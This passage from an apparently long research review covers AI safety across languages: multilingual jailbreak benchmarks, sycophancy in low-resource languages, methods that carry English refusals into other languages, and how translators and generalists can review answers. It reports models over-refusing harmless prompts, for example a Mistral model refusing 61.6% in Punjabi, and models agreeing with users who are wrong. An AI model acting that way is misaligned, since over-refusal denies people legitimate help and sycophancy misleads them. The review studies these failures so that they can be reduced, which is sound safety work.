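### Consistency in Indian languages

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on 500 prompts, a quarter of them harmless. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri wrote the prompts about South Asian matters such as caste, religion and politics instead of adapting an American or European test. Native speakers translated the prompts from English into 12 South Asian languages, and GPT-4o labelled each model's answer safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal.

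In all 12 languages, 12.8% of prompts received the same label. This measure is very strict. If each version of a prompt independently received its usual label 84% of the time, all 12 would match in only about 12% of cases. On a less strict measure, the models' consistency ranged from 58% to 85%.

Some label changes did not reflect a difference in harm. Under the researchers' definitions, a clear refusal could count as either "safe" or "refusal", so two equally harmless answers could get different labels. The grader also made mistakes. Its agreement with bilingual people on 3,000 answers, measured by kappa, was about 0.64. The researchers also cut answers off at 200 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Models often need more tokens per word in scripts such as Odia, so some answers labelled "ambiguous" may have been incomplete.

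GPT-4o mini gave unsafe answers 20.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so 2.6% of the time but refused 27% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Refusing that often would make the model nearly useless to a Punjabi speaker, but a developer who counted only harmful answers would miss the problem.

### When the safe answer is to disagree

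A patient who tells a chatbot that she plans to stop taking insulin needs the model to disagree with her rather than refuse to answer. Models tend to agree with users even when the user is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured it in 38 languages and six freely available models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. They gave each model a prompt and two prewritten replies, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused. They counted the reply to which the model assigned the higher average probability per token as the one it preferred. This let them test languages that the models write badly.

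All six models favoured agreement more often in five languages that rarely appear in instruction training, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in 19 high-resource languages. The rate rose from 24% to 35% for Llama 3.1 and from 28% to 57% for Mistral. The increase was about as large for dangerous topics as for harmless ones.

A model that understood nothing and chose at random would agree half the time, so Mistral's 57% could mostly reflect a failure to understand the language. Random choice can't explain why some models agreed more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, although a preference for the wording of one reply might.

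Training data made a clear difference. Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, was no more sycophantic in 14 low-resource languages, including Hindi and Tamil, than in the high-resource languages. But its sycophancy rate rose to 57% in the five least-covered languages. Developers therefore can't assume that good results in Tamil will hold in Khmer, even though both are usually described as low-resource.

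### Why the studies disagree

The studies tested different things, and several of their headline numbers can't be compared directly.

| Study | Models | Prompts | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 16 commercial models | translated from English | safety of the answer, graded by GPT-5.2 | English least safe for 22 of 61 configurations |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 and 70 billion parameters | generated by models in each language | safety of the answer, graded by other models | after English-only training, 3.3% and 9.1% unsafe in lower-resource languages |
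| Ivanova | one model with 14 billion parameters | machine-translated, then checked | share of prompts not refused | 4.9% in English, 92.0% in Tajik |
| Oppong and colleagues | models with 7–8 billion parameters | translated and localised | match with the English refusal direction | below 10% in 11 of 12 cases |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | ten models of various sizes | South Asian topics, translated from English | same label in all 12 languages | 12.8% |
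| Shah and colleagues | six models with 7–24 billion parameters | machine-translated opinions | preference for agreeing with the user | higher in the least-covered languages for all six |

The choice of model probably matters most. The largest failures come from small, freely available models, which often write poorly in the language being tested. The commercial models in Zhang's study rarely misunderstood prompts, and their makers may have used safety examples in many languages. Small models still matter because people can run them on cheap hardware where internet access is poor.

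The choice of language matters almost as much. Researchers call Latvian, Hindi, Tajik and Twi "low-resource", but answers in Latvian became much safer after English-only training, while models usually complied with harmful requests in Tajik.

Flawed prompts and grading can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. A bad translation can hide the harm in a request, so that a harmless reply looks like a failure. It can also confuse a model into giving a reply that looks like a refusal. Some prompts were harmless even before translation. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the English prompts in MultiJail, it judged 45 of the 315 mostly or entirely harmless, including one that asked how to stop criminals from using a stolen credit card number. A model that refused to answer this would be scored as safe. People checked GPT-5.2's grades in every language, but native speakers covered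 only Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the checkers read most other answers through Google Translate.

### Refusing a request and knowing the facts

Even if refusals transferred perfectly to other languages, many dangerous answers would remain. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave unsafe answers to at most 2% of harmful prompts in each of the 12 languages they tested. It almost always refused with the same English sentence. Yet when Inuwa-Dutse used the same model in Hausa, its output described a rat poison as a kind of locust and good for human health.

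Hausa is harder for the model than Latvian, which explains some of the contrast. But training the model to refuse harmful requests would not have prevented the Hausa error, because asking whether a product is good to eat is harmless, and the danger comes from a false answer. To answer correctly, the model must have learned what *shinkafar bera* is, which English examples about poisoning can't teach it.

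A refusal can also be the wrong answer. If a pharmacist asks in Hausa what to do for a customer who has swallowed the poison, a model that refuses every question about poison could delay treatment. Similarly, given the copyright prompt about *The Waste Land*, a model that learned from British examples to refuse to copy the poem would wrongly refuse a Cantonese-speaking user in Canada, even if its training carried over perfectly to Cantonese.

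Other requests are harmful in ways that only someone who knows the place can easily recognise, such as those that use caste insults, local names for drugs or coded phrases that encourage violence against a neighbouring group. English training may teach a model to refuse hate speech without teaching it which Odia words are hateful. Translated tests are a poor way to find such gaps because they cover only the harms that English-speaking authors thought of. Lemofouet and colleagues found this weakness across the studies they reviewed.

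For requests that are dangerous everywhere, the transfer of safety training from English can reduce the amount of expert review. A reviewer who checks whether a model refused to help with a nerve agent needs to read the language but doesn't need to be a chemist. The developer can therefore run one check per language instead of one for each professional field in each language. At 100 hours per check, as before, 50 languages would take 5,000 hours, compared with 25,000 if each of five fields needed its own check. The developer still has to check every language, because refusal rates vary too much between models and languages to predict from English alone. Low-resource languages may need repeated attempts at each prompt, since models' answers in them are less stable.

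Training methods that spread refusals more evenly across languages could make the language checks easier to pass, but the 25,000 hours of professional review would still be needed. A model that refuses everything it should in Hausa may still give the wrong dose of a malaria drug or name the wrong court for an eviction case in Kano, so someone who knows the medicine or the law would have to check its answers.

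## Training methods that reduce the need for local labels

Preference training in Hausa would normally start with Hausa speakers comparing thousands of answers. Each comparison is a label, a human judgment that a developer uses in training. Few languages other than English have many labels. Researchers have found several ways to train with English labels and few or none in the target language, all of which rely on cross-lingual transfer.

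### Preference training in a few languages

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) started with Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model that covers 23 languages and had received no preference training. They machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages and collected two answers to each. One model answered directly in the language, while a mainly English model answered in English and software translated the result. A reward model, which predicts the answer people would prefer, then ranked the two. It ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time, so much of what Aya learned from these rankings was probably to avoid sounding translated.

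GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. After training on English alone, the trained model won 46.3% of comparisons in the 22 other languages and lost 39.3%, with the rest tied. When the team spread the same number of prompts over English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese, the trained model won 54.9% and lost 35.5% in the remaining 18 languages. In both cases, the model wrote new answers throughout training and the reward model graded them. With a fixed set of answer pairs, English-only training brought almost no gain.

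Training this way saves a lot of labour. The biggest training set had 10,000 prompts in each of 22 languages. If people had compared the answers at two minutes a pair, the work would have taken more than 7,000 hours.

But Aya could already follow instructions in all 23 languages, which do not include Hausa. The test questions were also meant to avoid references to particular cultures or places, so the results don't show whether the answers suited local conditions.

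### Reward models trained in English

A developer can also train the reward model in one language and use it to train a model in another. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) tested this on summaries and conversations. In some settings, people preferred the resulting model to the one without this training more than 70% of the time. A reward model from a different language sometimes worked better than one from the target language.

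*Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) describes how to use such a reward model to create training data. The developer translates 10,000 prompts, has a language model write four answers to each in the target language, and keeps the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest as a preference pair.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) refined this method in *CroCo*. For each prompt, the model writes 64 answers. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one, and the answer scoring closest to two standard deviations below the average becomes the rejected one. If the scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the rejected answer is the one scoring closest to 6. Earlier work in English had found that models learn more this way than when the lowest-scoring answer is the rejected one.

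The reward model only has to rank answers correctly within each language. If it scores every Danish answer three points too low, the best Danish answer still comes first. This matters because scores from model judges and reward models can shift between languages, as *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports. But if the reward model has learned the wrong meaning of a Danish word, it may rank the wrong answer first, and training will then reinforce the mistake.

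The gains in untrained languages were small. A 9-billion-parameter European model improved by 0.5 points in Norwegian, 0.4 in Portuguese and 0.2 in Swedish, on test scores of around 50. Still, training the same model to imitate machine-translated answers lowered its scores by 5 to 8 points. The team also trained it separately in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, and a model judge preferred the new answers in all four.

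No person checked these answers, and the results for a smaller model depended on the judge. One judge preferred the new answers in all seven main languages, while a second slightly preferred the old ones in English and Danish. The second judge had been less accurate on a separate test, but a developer working in a language without such a test would not know which judge to trust.

A reward model also has to be proficient in the language it grades. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), which covers English, Spanish and Basque, found that teaching grading to a model already proficient in the language generally works better than training another model on grading examples in that language. Neither option is promising for a language in which no model is proficient.

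### Copying the English safety margin

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, designed a method specifically for safety. They measured how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one:

gap = average log-probability per token of the safe answer − the same average for the unsafe answer

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. These are natural logarithms, so a typical token of the safe answer was about 4.9 times as probable as a typical token of the unsafe one in English, but only 1.05 times as probable in Swahili. The model gave unsafe answers to 9% of harmful prompts in English and 57% in Swahili.

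MPO, short for multilingual reward gap optimisation, trains the model to have the same gap in every language. It minimises the average of

(β × gap in the target language − gap in English)² + ‖h − h₀‖²

The English gap comes from a frozen copy of the original model, and β is a scaling constant. If β is 1, the first term for Swahili starts at (0.05 − 1.58)², or about 2.3, and falls to zero as the Swahili gap rises to 1.58. In the second term, h is the model's internal representation of the English prompt and h₀ is the original model's representation of it, so the term penalises changes in how the model handles English.

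The input was only 100 English prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, which Google Translate converted into six languages. On MultiJail, the set of 315 harmful prompts from the previous section, MPO cut Llama's average failure rate from 31.9% to 6.0%, while ordinary preference training on the same data cut it to 14.7%. In Bengali, MPO reduced the rate from 49.5% to 12.4%. With the Swahili gap as the target instead of the English one, the average rose to 44.5%, which suggests that the improvement depended on using the English gap.

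All the languages in this MultiJail test were also in the training data. MPO also copies the model's English preferences into other languages, even where a local reviewer would disagree. Zhao and colleagues defend this by arguing that safety guidelines are universal. That argument is reasonable for bomb-making but doubtful for copyright, ethnic insults or medical advice.

### A model as its own teacher

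MPO needs translated answers, and translations into small languages are often poor. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids translated answers by using the model's own behaviour in English. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In self-distillation, both start as the same model.

Suppose the harmful request is in Javanese. The student sees only the Javanese text, while the teacher also sees the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Javanese. The student writes an answer, and at each token the researchers compare the probabilities that the student and teacher assign to possible next tokens. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's and leaves the teacher unchanged. The student eventually answers as if it had seen the English request.

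Some tokens matter more than others, especially those that begin a refusal. The method weights each token by the teacher's certainty multiplied by the student's disagreement. If the teacher's certainty is 0.9 and the student gives the teacher's preferred token a probability of 0.1, the disagreement is 0.9 and the weight is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the student already gives that token a probability of 0.95, the weight is only 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The method then rescales the weights within each answer.

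Qin and colleagues trained models in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them in ten languages. The table gives MultiJail failure rates in two languages not used in training.

| Training method | Llama 3 8B, Swahili | Llama 3 8B, Javanese | Qwen3 8B, Swahili | Qwen3 8B, Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 39.4% | 94.9% | 19.7% |
| Imitating safe answers | 50.8% | 6.4% | 96.2% | 35.9% |
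| Ordinary preference training | 53.3% | 6.7% | 94.9% | 23.2% |
| MPO | 14.9% | 22.2% | 72.4% | 22.9% |
| Self-distillation | 4.1% | 5.1% | 67.6% | 16.8% |

The Llama results are impressive, although the team ran the rival methods itself and may have tuned its own method more carefully. Llama's scores on general exam questions barely changed. Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, improved much less. Every method in the table except self-distillation made Qwen3 worse in Javanese.

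Qwen3's failure rates in Swahili count unusable answers as well as unsafe ones. With a variant of self-distillation that trains on the teacher's answers, 57.1% of answers were unusable and 6.7% were unsafe, for a total failure rate of 63.8%. The model had reasoned safely in English but could not write the reply in Swahili, a problem that more safety training is unlikely to fix.

Self-distillation works only if the model is already safe in English and the translated requests are accurate. Giving the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English request cut Llama's score on general exam questions from 48% to 19%.

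### When borrowed refusals make a model less safe

Distillation from a different model can make the trained model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o1-mini answer about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, then trained three smaller models to imitate its replies. On the MultiJail benchmark, the share of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3. Llama 3's increase, from 12.5% to 13.9%, could be due to chance.

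The researchers partly blame what they call boundary refusals, which made up about a third of o1-mini's replies. These are careful answers that discuss a sensitive subject, such as a disputed historical event, without saying anything harmful. A small model may learn to discuss the subject without learning where to stop. When the researchers kept only simple refusals, the share of unsafe replies fell to 5.9% for Llama and 4.0% for Qwen3, both lower than before any training. Gemma's was still 12.0%.

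Even with filtering, Llama's accuracy on maths problems still fell from 70% to 61%. A model trained only on flat refusals may also be worse at questions that need a careful answer, such as a pharmacist's question about a poison.

The effects in untrained languages were unpredictable. In Swahili and Javanese, Llama gave slightly fewer unsafe answers. Qwen3 gave fewer unusable answers but more unsafe ones, because it had become more fluent without becoming better at refusing. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an experiment in which teaching models new languages made them less safe even though the examples were harmless, so a developer that improves a model's Hausa should test its refusals again.

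### Changing only the parts that languages share

If a small part of a model controls refusals in several languages, a developer could train only that part. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for such a part among the model's neurons, which here means single rows or columns in its tables of weights. They switched off each neuron and measured how much the model's output changed on harmful and harmless prompts. In each layer, they took the 3% of neurons that mattered most for harmful prompts and removed any that also ranked in the top 3% for harmless ones. A neuron counted as shared if it passed this test in both English and another language.

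Shared neurons made up less than 0.3% of the total. Switching them off in Qwen3 raised the failure rate in non-English languages from 22% to 34%, while switching off random neurons raised it only to 23%. The team then translated 802 harmful English requests and their refusals into the target languages. They trained only the English safety neurons on the translations, aiming to make harmful requests in other languages activate more of these neurons.

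In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extended the search to pathways, which are connections between safety neurons in neighbouring layers. They kept a connection if the two neurons tended to activate together on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones, or if changing the first had an unusually large effect on the second. They updated less than 1% of the model's parameters. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the average MultiJail failure rate across English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili fell from 12.3% to 2.3%. The rate was 7.4% with MPO and 3.3% with the shared-neuron method.

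The last two methods differ by only about 16 answers out of 1,575, and GPT-4o graded them all. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human graders on 300 MultiJail answers, GPT-4o marked 150 as unsafe and the humans marked 136. That difference of almost five percentage points is much larger than the one between the two methods, so it is too early to say that pathways work better than neurons.

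Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, change the weights without any training. They calculate the edit ΔW that minimises

‖X_harmful ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_harmless ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

Here X_harmful and X_harmless are the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts, and D is the difference between the safety neurons' current response in the target language and their response in English. The first term closes that difference, the second keeps the response to harmless prompts nearly the same, and the third keeps the edit small. The constants γ and λ balance the three terms. The problem has an exact solution, so finding the edit takes only a few example prompts and one calculation.

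Liang and colleagues also found that simply amplifying the English safety neurons helps some languages less than others because low-resource languages share fewer safety neurons with English and with one another. This fits Ivanova's finding that the English refusal direction had a limited effect in Bashkir and Tajik. Methods that rely on parts of the model shared across languages may therefore be weakest in the languages with the fewest reviewers.

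### What native speakers' examples add

All the safety methods so far start from harms that somebody described in English. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) instead paid native speakers of eight languages to write roughly 900 harmful prompts each and label every one as a global or a local harm. People anywhere would recognise a global harm, such as a request for help with suicide, but recognising a local harm requires knowledge of a culture or its history. For example, one Filipino prompt asked why the Badjao should not be educated. To see the harm, a reader has to know that the Badjao are an Indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out. About a third of the prompts were local, from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

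For training, the team took 50 global and 50 local prompts in each of six languages. One model wrote variations on them, two models answered, and GPT-4 chose the better answers. The team then gave Aya 23 preference training on the global examples, the local ones or both, mixed with ordinary prompts.

| Safety examples in training | Harmful answers to local prompts | Harmful answers to global prompts |
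|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | about 26% | about 36% |
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Global and local | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Global examples greatly reduced local harms, which should help developers who have only English data. But local examples worked better against both local and global harms. They also beat the combination of the two sets, and nobody has explained why. Perhaps local prompts are more varied, so the model learns a broader idea of harm. When the team trained the model only to imitate good answers, results from the three sets were much closer, so the advantage of local examples may depend on the training method.

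The comparison also relies on grades from GPT-4, which may itself miss local harms. Even so, 50 prompts per language is little to ask of native speakers. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a larger project, CultureGuard, in which AI models wrote culturally adapted examples and native speakers checked them. A safety filter trained on these examples did better outside English than filters trained on translated English data.

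### What still needs local checking

Most of these methods need fewer local labels for training, but their evaluations also leave out local people. Evaluations of MPO, self-distillation, and the neuron and pathway methods all use a model judge and translated prompts, which tend to miss local harms.

Native speakers can judge far more answers harmful than GPT-4 does. In the Aya study, GPT-4 rated 30.8% of the original model's answers as harmful, while native speakers rated 56.7% as harmful. After the model was trained on both kinds of harm, the figures fell to 14.4% and 30.5%. Training roughly halved the share of harmful answers by either measure, but a developer who relied on GPT-4 would have estimated that share at about half of what native speakers found.

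Researchers also count failures differently. Before training, Qwen3 had a MultiJail failure rate of 5.7% in the o1-mini experiment and 21.7% in the self-distillation study. Much of the difference comes from Swahili, where most of its answers were unusable. Unusable answers counted as failures only in the self-distillation study. Someone who reads Swahili can tell dangerous answers from useless ones, and developers need that distinction because the two problems have different remedies.

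The usual checks for side effects, such as exam and maths questions, are also unlikely to reveal that a model has started refusing legitimate questions.

With these methods, the time of a developer's few local reviewers is therefore better spent on writing prompts and checking answers than on producing training data. Training data is already cheaper than checking. Qin and colleagues estimate that data for ordinary preference training would have cost them $1,200, because GPT-4o would have written it. At the rates used earlier, two people checking 300 answers in one language would cost $10,000. Writing 50 local prompts at ten minutes each would take one person about eight hours.

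## Translators and bilingual generalists as reviewers

A developer that can't find a doctor who reads Hausa can usually find a Hausa speaker and a doctor separately. It can combine their skills in several ways, each of which misses different mistakes.

### Dividing the work between two people

The developer can have a translator or software put the question and the model's answer into English, have an English-speaking doctor or lawyer grade the translation, and record that grade for the original answer. The expert will catch an overdose or a wrong filing deadline if the translation preserves it. But she can't tell whether the original was rude, clumsy or barely readable, because translators tend to write decent English whatever the source looks like. She will also blame the model for any mistakes the translator makes.

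Experts can also write a rubric for each question, which a bilingual generalist then applies to the original answer. For the customer in Kano who swallowed rat poison, the rubric might give points for sending him to hospital immediately and deduct them for telling him to wait for symptoms. With this rubric, the schoolteacher who would have let "wait at home" pass can catch it. But a rubric covers only the mistakes its writers thought of. If an answer sends the man to hospital and also recommends a home remedy that makes the poisoning worse, the teacher has no reason to deduct points unless a criterion mentions remedies. He may also mark a good answer down because it makes a required point in words he doesn't recognise.

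A native speaker and a distant specialist can also review each answer together. The native speaker explains the answer in a language they share, the specialist asks questions, and they agree on a grade. A question such as "Does it say how long to wait?" can expose a gap that a written translation would hide. But the specialist still relies on the native speaker to mention anything odd, and if neither knows local practice, their guess is recorded as expert judgment. Working together takes as many hours as two independent reviews but produces only one opinion per answer.

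### How a translator can repair a dangerous sentence

Suppose a model tells a Tanzanian mother how to give her child artemether-lumefantrine, a common malaria treatment. The second dose is due eight hours after the first. The model writes:

*Mpe mtoto dozi ya pili baada ya saa nane.*

Swahili speakers count the hours of the day from six o'clock, so *saa nane* can mean either "eight hours" or "two o'clock". The sentence could therefore mean that the mother should give the second dose after eight hours or after two o'clock. If she gave the first dose at one in the afternoon, she would wait until nine at night under the first reading, but might give the second dose about an hour later under the other.

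English has no phrase with both meanings, so the translator has to choose. A good translator knows that doses come at intervals and writes "after eight hours". The English-speaking doctor sees the correct interval and approves the answer. By working out what the writer probably meant, the translator has removed the answer's only flaw.

The developer could ask translators to note every sentence that has a second plausible reading. It could also skip the translation and ask several Swahili-speaking parents what time they would give the second dose if they gave the first at one o'clock. The parents need no medical training to answer, and a doctor who speaks no Swahili can check whether they gave the correct answer, nine o'clock.

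Translating too literally causes the opposite problem. *Promising practices for the monitoring and evaluation of gender-based violence risk mitigation* describes an aid organisation in Myanmar that translated "gender-based violence" word for word as "sex-based violence", which caused confusion. A specialist given such a translation might fail an answer that was clear in the original.

### How often translation changes the meaning

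*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed measurements. Professional translators and Microsoft's translation software each translated 34 sets of instructions that a Seattle children's hospital had given to families going home, into four languages. Other translators then graded the results in 148 short sections, without knowing which were the software's. An error counted as clinically important if it could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

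| Language | Sections with an important error: professional | Sections: software | Whole instructions with an important error: professional | Whole instructions: software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 12% | 24% |
| Vietnamese | 14% | 41% | 38% | 82% |
| Chinese | 20% | 52% | 59% | 88% |
| Somali | 13% | 92% | 32% | 97% |

One translation error turned a feeding tube that runs through the nose into a "test tube". Another turned "changes in sensation" after surgery into "changes in poetry". A doctor would probably question the word "poetry", but a third error left out an instruction to take rescue medicine, and omissions are much harder to notice.

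These translations went from English into other languages. Reviewing a model's answers requires translation into English, which is usually easier for software, and translation software has also improved. But if professionals translating into English made important errors as often as they did with the Vietnamese instructions, 38% of the time, about 115 of 300 answers would reach the expert with a mistake the model did not make. A developer could not tell from the expert's grades whether the model's own failure rate was 1% or 5%.

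Language models now produce respectable translations even in some small languages. In *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), two health professionals rated medical texts translated into Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste. Human translations averaged 4.53 out of 5 for medical accuracy, and a language model's averaged 4.18. The gap in fluency was slightly wider, at 4.33 to 3.86. People and the model often did badly on different texts, so comparing the two versions might expose errors in both.

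Machine translation can be poor even in widely spoken languages. For *CLINIC* (2025), a test of health answers in many languages, bilingual reviewers scored machine translations on a five-point scale where 3 meant average. Bengali scored 2.5 and Hindi 2.9. Splitting the translation prompt into two steps raised the scores to 3.1 and 3.2.

All these figures come from medicine, and error rates in legal text could be quite different. A translator who turns "may" into "must" changes a tenant's rights, but the sentence still reads well.

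### Whether a generalist would give a specialist's grade

To find out what a developer loses by using generalists, researchers could have doctors and lay native speakers grade the same non-English answers, then compare the errors each group caught. Such published comparisons are hard to find. Researchers more often compare experts with AI models, as *HealMed* (2026) does in Chinese, Japanese and Thai.

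Doctors disagree with each other, which limits how closely a generalist's judgments could match theirs. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judging whether answers were correct had an average kappa of 0.61. A generalist who reached 0.55 with those physicians would agree with them almost as much as they agreed with each other, but the developer would still have to read the individual verdicts to see whether the generalist had missed the dangerous answers.

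The nearest evidence comes from reviews of translations. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, community volunteers judged 6% of Spanish translations and 18% of Chinese ones inaccurate. Professional translators in an earlier study found 8% and 19%. The rates are similar, but the groups read different texts, so they might not flag the same sentences if given the same text. Both groups could also check the translations against a correct English original, which is far easier than judging whether a model's advice is right.

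Bilingual people can also agree closely on which translation errors matter medically. In *Predicting Risks of Machine Translations of Public Health Resources*, two translators compared Google's Chinese versions of World Health Organization texts with human translations. They agreed on which errors were clinically significant, with a kappa of 0.94. Their agreement shows that they shared a standard, though a doctor might have applied a different one.

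Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025) used generalists to review chatbots' answers about migration and asylum, a field where the law matters. Experts wrote 120 prompts, and native speakers from the group Respond Crisis Translation graded the answers in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish on six criteria, including tone, safety and factual accuracy. The graders could use Google to check the laws and organisations that an answer mentioned, but they did not always do so fully, and Taraaz warns that this part of the data may be unreliable. Generalists would be expected to find these checks harder than judging tone, because finding out whether an asylum rule is still in force may take a lawyer.

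### Translated tests that keep foreign assumptions

Bilingual generalists often check translated tests too, but even a faithful translation can test knowledge specific to another country. MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions in English, includes questions on American law and history. A question on American contract law still requires knowledge of American law after it has been flawlessly translated into Hausa.

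*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by having professional and community annotators label each question they reviewed as culturally sensitive or not, so developers can score the two groups separately. Such labels work best when a question's assumptions are easy to see. The American blood-pressure categories that Japanese doctors had to replace in HealthBench look like neutral facts to anyone without medical training, so a generalist would translate them correctly without flagging them.

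Even medical experts can miss a text's assumptions about local practice if their instructions don't mention them. For *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), medical experts reviewed 300 translated samples in each of six languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. At least two experts rated each sample for accuracy, fluency and completeness. A precise Yoruba translation of a guideline that no Nigerian hospital follows could get full marks on all three.

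The alternative is to build tests from local material. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) gives the example of INCLUDE, a test built from local exams, with questions on local history, politics and geography. But this only works if exams exist in the language. Where medical schools teach in English or French, there may be no medical exam in Hausa or Wolof to use.

### What fluent outsiders miss in Rohingya

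A reviewer who lives near a community and is fluent in a closely related language can still be unsuitable. About 900,000 Rohingya refugees from Myanmar live around Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh, where many local people speak Chittagonian, a close relative of Rohingya. In a survey of aid workers cited in CLEAR Global's *Learning review of language inclusion in the Rohingya response* (2023), 74% said their organisation still used Chittagonian-speaking staff for daily communication with refugees. The languages differ enough to cause misunderstandings, especially with older people and children.

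Even simple words differ between Bangla, Chittagonian and Rohingya. *What Matters?* (2019), a bulletin for aid workers, describes a training exercise in which people name five pictures, including a dog and a child, in all three languages. They start arguing within minutes, partly because Rohingya has different words for a boy and a girl.

Hiring refugees only partly solves the problem. The nonprofit Translators without Borders (2021) interviewed eleven men who had spent all or most of their lives in Bangladesh's older camps. All eleven said they were fluent in Chittagonian, but only five said they were fluent in Rohingya. The sample is tiny, but recruiters may meet men like these first because they can talk easily with Bangladeshi staff.

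Reviewers of answers about women's health need to judge tone as well as terminology. Devex's *700 words and expressions to help aid workers communicate with Rohingya refugees* describes a glossary of terms, including some about gender, in the five languages spoken in the camps. In Translators without Borders' *Bridging community and humanitarian approaches to SRH in Rohingya communities* (2022), refugees asked for a soft, polite tone and for Rohingya without any Chittagonian, Bangla or English mixed in. They usually found outreach workers better at this than clinic staff. A male doctor from Chittagong might therefore approve a medically correct answer that a Rohingya woman would be too embarrassed to discuss.

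Translators without Borders found that people often don't understand what they are told about reproductive health. Asking them what they would do next is a safer check than asking whether they understood, because some may say yes out of politeness.

Rohingya also has no standard script. Health researchers had to spell Rohingya words in both Latin and Bangla letters for NYU Global TIES for Children's *iRRRd Glossary*. This would also make it harder for a developer to test a voice assistant. Two transcribers could spell the same word differently and both be right, but software comparing their transcripts would count an error.

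Transcribers also have to decide whether to write what a speaker said or what they consider the proper form. The University of Western Australia's *Transcribing speech shapes power and bias* explains that every set of transcription rules contains assumptions about standard speech. If a Chittagonian speaker "corrects" a Rohingya woman's word to the one he knows, the transcript will look correct, and a model trained on it will learn his word instead of hers. Young men with urban accents already dominate many voice datasets, according to CLEAR Global's *Why the data behind voice technology matters*, and rural women may use different terms. A developer should therefore settle the spelling rules with a range of speakers, including older women, before scoring anything.

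### Letting generalists screen first

Reviewers can spot many failures without professional training. Artemova, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *Low-resource High-Impact*, warn that models writing in small languages often invent words or slip into a larger neighbouring language. Any native speaker would notice this, just as the Twi speakers noticed the stray Bible verses in one model's answers. Native speakers can also recognise an insult, or a reply in English to someone who wrote in Hausa. Generalists are cheaper and easier to find than doctors and lawyers, so it makes sense for them to review answers first.

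Having a generalist screen answers first saves more specialist time when the model writes badly. After one kind of safety training, 57% of the small model Qwen3's answers in Swahili were unusable. A generalist could remove about 171 of 300 answers, leaving 129 for the doctors. If two doctors each spent ten minutes on every answer, they would then need 43 hours between them instead of 100. If only 2% of a better model's answers were incoherent, the doctors would still have 294 to read.

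Screening by generalists works when they can reject answers but not approve them. Martos and colleagues had paediatricians decide the cases in which translators were unsure whether an error mattered, but those translators could compare the translation with the English original. A generalist who reads only a model's answer in fluent Hausa has nothing to compare it with and no reason to doubt a wrong dose, so it isn't enough to send specialists only the answers that generalists doubt. Every answer that passes the language check should go to a specialist, or at least a random sample should if there are too many.

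The generalist must also speak the same variety of the language as the users, and the developer has to check that the screening works. Artemova and colleagues recommend an exam before the work starts and control tasks, which are items with known answers mixed in with the rest. In their example, control tasks add 10% to the workload, so 300 answers would need 30 extra ones that contain gibberish or insults or are in the wrong language, with rare failures appearing more often than in real use.

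A generalist who catches 29 of the 30 errors is a good judge of whether the model writes acceptable Hausa. If no specialist then reads the remaining answers, the developer has tested only the model's Hausa and shouldn't present the result as a test of medical safety.

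## Professionals living abroad as reviewers

A developer that can't recruit a pharmacist in Kano may find a Hausa-speaking one in London. She has the language and the professional training, so nobody has to translate for her or write her a rubric. She has a reliable internet connection and lives in a country where AI companies already recruit, and hiring her takes nobody away from patients in Nigeria. But, like the emigrant pharmacist in the rat-poison example, she may no longer know local practice.

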